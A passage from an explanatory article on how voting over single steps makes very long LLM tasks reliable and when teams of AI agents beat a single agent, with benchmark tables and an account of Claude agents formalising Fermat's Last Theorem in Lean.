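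The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves. The last column uses the step accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 mini, the model they chose.

| Required lead | Chance of a flawless run at 99% step accuracy | Chance at 99.78% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 34% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

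At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer, so the task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. A lead of five would be enough for about 100 million moves. Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

### Choosing the model

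Before the full run, the researchers tested ten model settings on a sample of moves. For each setting, they calculated the lead needed for a 95% chance of a flawless run, and the expected cost. The table shows some of the estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

| Model | Errors per step | Required lead | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
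| GPT-4.1 mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

GPT-OSS-20B looked cheapest even though it made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini, because its tokens cost an eighth as much. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because they found OpenAI's service more dependable over millions of calls. The reasoning model o3-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, but not by enough to justify its price. Voting would not have helped Llama 3.2 3B, which got every sampled step wrong.

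### The move that took 18 votes

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. But 10,000 moves are only about 1% of the puzzle, so the sample could easily have missed a few unusually hard ones.

The full run did contain such a move at step 10,241, where the program needed 18 votes to reach a decision. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. In some replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg.

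In the two wrong replies the paper prints, the model makes this illegal move but puts disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. The program counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the illegal move. The right answer won, and its lead grew as the researchers drew more samples. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt between votes could make such shared errors less likely.

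### Why voting barely helped with long sums

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of words whose values a model could add up in one reply. The main difference from MAKER is probably that MAKER votes on one move at a time, while each vote in the adding test was a total for the whole list.

Because errors compound, the right total for a long list might never appear among the samples, so voting couldn't select it. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the compute needed for reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call. Asking again also doesn't give a model more compute for each answer if it has to answer without a chain of thought.

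The context mattered too. When Sinha and colleagues had models vote on each turn of the longer task, each vote covered only one addition, but the model drew every sample from the same history, including its earlier mistakes. In MAKER, each call receives only the latest position, which the previous vote settled.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones face each other with one empty space between them, and the two colours have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. With *n* checkers of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and the model made one move per call.

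The table gives the share of runs that solved the puzzle. Voting required a lead of three votes. The last column shows LEAD, the researchers' own method, which lets the model look several moves ahead. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
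| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

So a method that worked for a million moves of one puzzle failed within 255 moves of another. GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so length can't be the reason. Most moves were almost free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong replies all agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

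The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong board. o4-mini tended to leave a checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, so positions are easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers as well, but didn't test this.

They doubt that MAKER's warning signs would catch such consistent errors, but in this case a simple check probably would. MAKER rejected any position with a missing or duplicated disk, and a similar program could reject any board with the wrong number of checkers. Even simpler, the model could choose the move and ordinary code could update the board. The experiment ruled out such tools because it was meant to test the models' own abilities, but a developer could use them.

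### Steps can be too small

LEAD first samples several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the move already made, then counts votes for the current move until one answer leads by three votes.

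A model can get a hard move right more often if it starts a move or two earlier. On the hardest move of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Removing the earlier starting point from LEAD reduced o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers from 76% to 0%.

Because of the extra work, LEAD used about 7.8 million tokens per solution for GPT-5.2 on the 15-checker puzzle, compared with 1.4 million for ordinary voting. LEAD can also miss a hard move if all the first samples give the same wrong answer. To avoid this on the 17-checker puzzle, the researchers had to increase the number of first samples from 17 to 70.

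Pushkin and Abbé also tried giving the model the current position and letting it make any number of moves before starting afresh. One call per move generally worked better, so the benefit of small steps doesn't come only from a shorter context. But GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles with several moves per call.

### Who decides where to cut?

In both puzzles, people had defined the steps and supplied the strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER as a way to carry out a known plan, and names planning and generating ideas as the next goals. A few lines of code could follow the same Hanoi strategy without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and explain that they used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out very long tasks. The method is useful in practice only for tasks where a program can't do the steps itself but can compare different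 answers to each step.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried to automate splitting a task into steps, using multiplication as the test. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and further calls voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the parts were simple enough to solve directly. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and 95% of the six-digit pairs. But methods for splitting up a multiplication appear in schoolbooks, so the model may have reproduced a good method instead of discovering one.

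Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that in most real work, nobody knows in advance where each step should begin and end. Their system is meant to learn these boundaries, but the test task was again the Tower of Hanoi, with each move of the solution assigned in advance to a place on a grid of agents. The test therefore doesn't show that the system can find the boundaries.

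The best way to divide a task may also depend on which system solves the parts. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested this on writing programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. One model learned to set intermediate goals that suited the particular solver, and another learned to set them without regard to the solver. On tasks from an outside source, the first approach solved 42.3% and the second 33.0%, although results varied considerably between runs. The first model's goals matched the reference solutions less often, so a division that looks right to a person isn't always the most useful.

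### Less regular work

Business tasks contain many kinds of steps, and a system has to work out how they depend on each other. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides a task into a tree of small actions, gives each action to several language models, and groups similar answers before counting votes. Using different models is a sensible precaution, because Pushkin and Abbé found that the moves one model had trouble with were mostly not the ones that troubled another.

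The paper reports that the system was 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent across three business uses. Dividing 50,000 errors per million (the paper's example of a 5% error rate) by 3.4 per million (its target, the "Six Sigma" quality standard) gives the same figure, so it may come from the voting formula rather than from counting errors. Measuring such a low error rate directly would take millions of actions with known answers.

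The parts of a real task also often constrain each other, so one part can be checked against another. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse this case with mathematics developed for correcting errors in transmitted data. They treat a task as many small claims, such as the steps of a proof, with checks that each cover a few claims. If a check on three steps passes, all three are right, but a failed check identifies the faulty step only once the other two are known to be right.

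The theory gives a threshold for how often agents and checkers can fail to answer before the network can no longer settle most of the claims. Some small groups of claims also stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run, unless added checks connect them to claims outside the group. The theory assumes that agents may stay silent or lose a message but never assert anything false, so it doesn't cover a model that confidently reports a game board with a piece missing.

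## Do teams of agents outperform a single agent?

A team of agents can outperform a single agent when the work splits into parts that don't depend on each other. When each step depends on the one before, a team can do much worse, because the agents spend their effort keeping one another informed. Teams also usually cost more, even when they don't perform better.

### Four ways to organise a team

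An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a command, reads the result and chooses its next action. In a team, several agents work on one task, each with its own context. No agent's context contains everything in the others', so the agents have to share information by compressing it into messages.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They counted turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

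| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate their findings over three rounds | 26.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator divides the task among three agents, checks their results and combines them, in up to five rounds | 27.7 |
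| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, which can also message each other | 44.3 |

Commercial tools use these designs too. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a centralised version in Anthropic's coding tool, where a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel.

### Results on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which GPT-5 was the most capable. They ran all nine models in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations. The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements.

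| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars and other office work) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
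| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

The paper reports these differences as relative changes. The centralised team gained 80.8% (28 percentage points) on Finance Agent, and the independent team lost 70.0% (40 points) on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus, scoring 34.7%, and on WorkBench, scoring 66.4%. On PlanCraft, hybrid teams did best of the teams but scored only 34.6%.

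The agents' records show why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one action and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third job was necessary. On a question about a merger, by contrast, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined what they found.

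Kim and colleagues say that they gave every arrangement the same amount of computation, but some of their figures don't fit this. A single agent could go through its loop at most 10 times per task, while the three workers in a centralised team could do so 45 times in total. The reported success per token also implies that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain on Finance Agent, but not the losses on the other benchmarks, where the teams had the same advantage.

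### Does a capable agent still benefit from help?

A team has less to add when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues estimated where the benefit ends by fitting a statistical model to all 260 results. In that model, the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

Here *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect falls to zero when *b* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the model predicts that more agents will lower the score.

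The true threshold could lie well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number also stopped being statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The strongest result to survive that correction was that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. Kim and colleagues present this as confirmation of the threshold, but it mostly shows that some tasks are easier than others.

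Some of their averages also contradict the rule. A single agent scored well above 45% on WorkBench, yet decentralised teams did better still. On Terminal-Bench it scored well below 45%, yet centralised teams did worse. The rule's predictions of whether teams would help were correct in 15 of 16 cases (94%) for individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each score in those cases is based on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 points. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle.

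On BrowseComp-Plus, three newer models each scored higher in their best team than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The statistical model had predicted that hybrid teams would score highest for all three, but they did not for any.

The model explained about 37% of the variation in scores on results not used to fit it. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated therefore added almost nothing to the prediction. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but these came from the same six benchmarks, so they don't show that it would predict well for a new kind of task.

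### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. They conclude that a coordinator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer.

These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The 17.2 for independent teams is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports that these teams had no coordination failures, as their members never communicated. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the tasks on average and single agents failed 53.4%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as many, not 17 times as many. In the statistical model, neither error amplification by itself nor its interaction with the number of tools reliably predicted a system's score.

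The independent teams were also weaker than they needed to be, because the program joined their three answers without a vote or any test. The result is evidence against merging unchecked work, but it is not much evidence for or against majority voting, or running several attempts and keeping one that passes a sound verifier.

The kinds of mistake each team made are a better guide to what coordinators do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists 14 ways teams of agents fail, covering faulty specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or inadequate checks. Building on that list, Kim and colleagues found that agents in centralised teams overlooked something established earlier in the task at a rate of 8.3%, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%.

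Communication between agents created new errors, such as misread messages and two agents claiming the same job. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrids, which had the most complicated rules for which agents communicate with each other.

### The price of coordination

If every agent can talk to every other, three agents have three possible connections and ten agents have 45. The number of turns grew more slowly than that in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but still faster than the number of agents:

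turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

Here *n* is the number of agents, so going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent less for its own part of the work, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes severe beyond three or four agents. However, in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

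Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size in web development. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about how adding people can slow a software project down. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the model Kimi K2. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose.

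The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so this result doesn't make eight the most efficient size. If one agent uses 1,000 tokens on a job and eight agents use 4,000 between them, use per agent has halved, but the job takes four times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues also didn't report how the quality of the applications changed with team size, so it's unclear whether the extra tokens produced better software.

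They then tested their own centralised design on five applications. It completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens but took 34% longer. With only five applications, the 3.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Their design also beat MetaGPT, another team of agents, by 84% to 51%, but used four times as many tokens.

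Teams of agents can do much worse than a single agent when they serve customers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares single agents and teams on service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Teams did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company shown, and by 30.5 points on average. The largest loss was 80.7 points, for Gemini 3 Flash on telecoms tasks. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations labelled "exhausted", which probably means the team used up its allowance before it finished. A larger allowance might recover some of that loss, but not the 8.1 points that came from conversations the teams finished.

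Even two agents can hinder each other. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, senior author of a study of paired coding agents, says the best ones lose nearly half their capability when they share work.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a more productive team. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), teams of ten o3 agents completed 34 tasks on average, while teams of ten agents running the smaller o3-mini completed 103. The o3 agents sent 29 messages per completed task, compared with about four for the o3-mini agents. Doubling the teams to 20 agents raised output to 73 tasks for o3 and 187 for o3-mini, but the paper's measure of efficiency fell by more than half for both. A larger team may therefore be worthwhile when speed matters more than efficiency.

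### Where extra agents help

The number of independent jobs matters more than the number of agents. *MECoBench* (2026) tested image-capable models on tasks in simulated physical environments. When the work could be done in parallel, most models did better with a second agent, and weak and mid-level models gained most. This fits the idea that teams help most when a single agent does badly. But a second agent in a simulated environment can also work in a different place at the same time, an advantage it wouldn't have if both agents were reading the same document.

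Teams of small models can also replace a larger one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a coordinator with a few specialised helpers outperformed much larger single models with direct access to the same tools. The tasks relied heavily on tools and included fact-finding, science questions and mathematics. Kim and colleagues found signs that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many tools, but they compared a team with a single agent running the same model, which is a different question. A team may therefore be a cheap way to use small models even if it isn't the best way to use a large model.

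The studies also disagree about where to put the strongest model. In the study of small agents, the coordinator's ability mattered most, and letting the workers reason at length helped little or made results worse. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers for all three companies' models. But the differences were only 2 to 5 points on 100 web-browsing tasks, too small to be conclusive.

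### How dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026 is a much larger example of teamwork than any of these benchmarks. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, with occasional direction from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens.

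The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, but according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they then lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. Lean could reject a faulty proof but couldn't determine what an agent should work on next.

The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed. It organized work into cards, each holding one theorem statement and its proof once one existed. The cards formed a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which unproved statements were ready for work. Each card had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for results and reuse them. Statements and proofs were in separate files, which sped up Lean's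 checks and let many agents work without editing the same file.

The graph also helped the agents keep track of the project. An agent's context can't hold a project of this size, and a new agent starts with no memory of it. Developers of long-running agents usually solve this by keeping a written plan and a progress file outside the context, which an agent reads when it starts. Prove2Me's graph served as both, since it showed what remained to be done and what the agents had already proved.

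Lean checked every proof but couldn't detect that a statement was false, so an agent could have spent days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually examined a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early.

The agents also corrected one another's reasoning and plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another was relying on a false claim about the denominators in a family of series. The second agent worked through an example, agreed and abandoned its approach. On the fourth day, an agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days and found that the proof needed a theorem by Ken Ribet, which the project had expected to take months.

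These cases show that reviews by separate agents can catch real mistakes. They don't show how many mistakes the reviews missed, or whether a single agent reviewing its own statements in a fresh context would have done as well, because Anthropic didn't compare the two. The same is true of another project Anthropic describes, in which Claude checked a new result in number theory by having other agents review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch.

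### What people contributed

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng's instructions were mostly about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents sometimes greatly overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for the Mazur theorem, but they finished it that evening.

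But the agents were following a known proof, Andrew Wiles's from the 1990s, as three other mathematicians had later set it out, and they adapted 106 files from two existing Lean projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The agents still had to plan a great deal, since they had to break a published argument into some 30,000 theorems. Dividing that work is easier than searching for an unknown proof, because the main milestones are known in advance.

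The clearest benefit of the team was speed. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need almost two years to write six billion tokens. Nobody has tested whether a single agent could finish the proof in that time, so the project doesn't show that a team can solve problems that one agent can't.

### Doing it again with less structure

Two months later, Anthropic tested how much of the structure the agents still needed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

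The researchers replaced the specialised platform with general tools. The lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts. Agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own branch of the project's files and submitted them to a common version, where a grader checked them. The second system no longer had a purpose-built graph or human direction, but it kept a shared record and an outside check on every result. It also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

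Computing resources were a limit too. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The researchers therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

The second team also started with much more help. The researchers gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of dividing such a project, and the second team didn't have to do it. The model, the number of agents and the tools had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from better models. But it shows that a purpose-built platform isn't essential once the agents have good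 milestones, a shared record and a reliable way to check their work.
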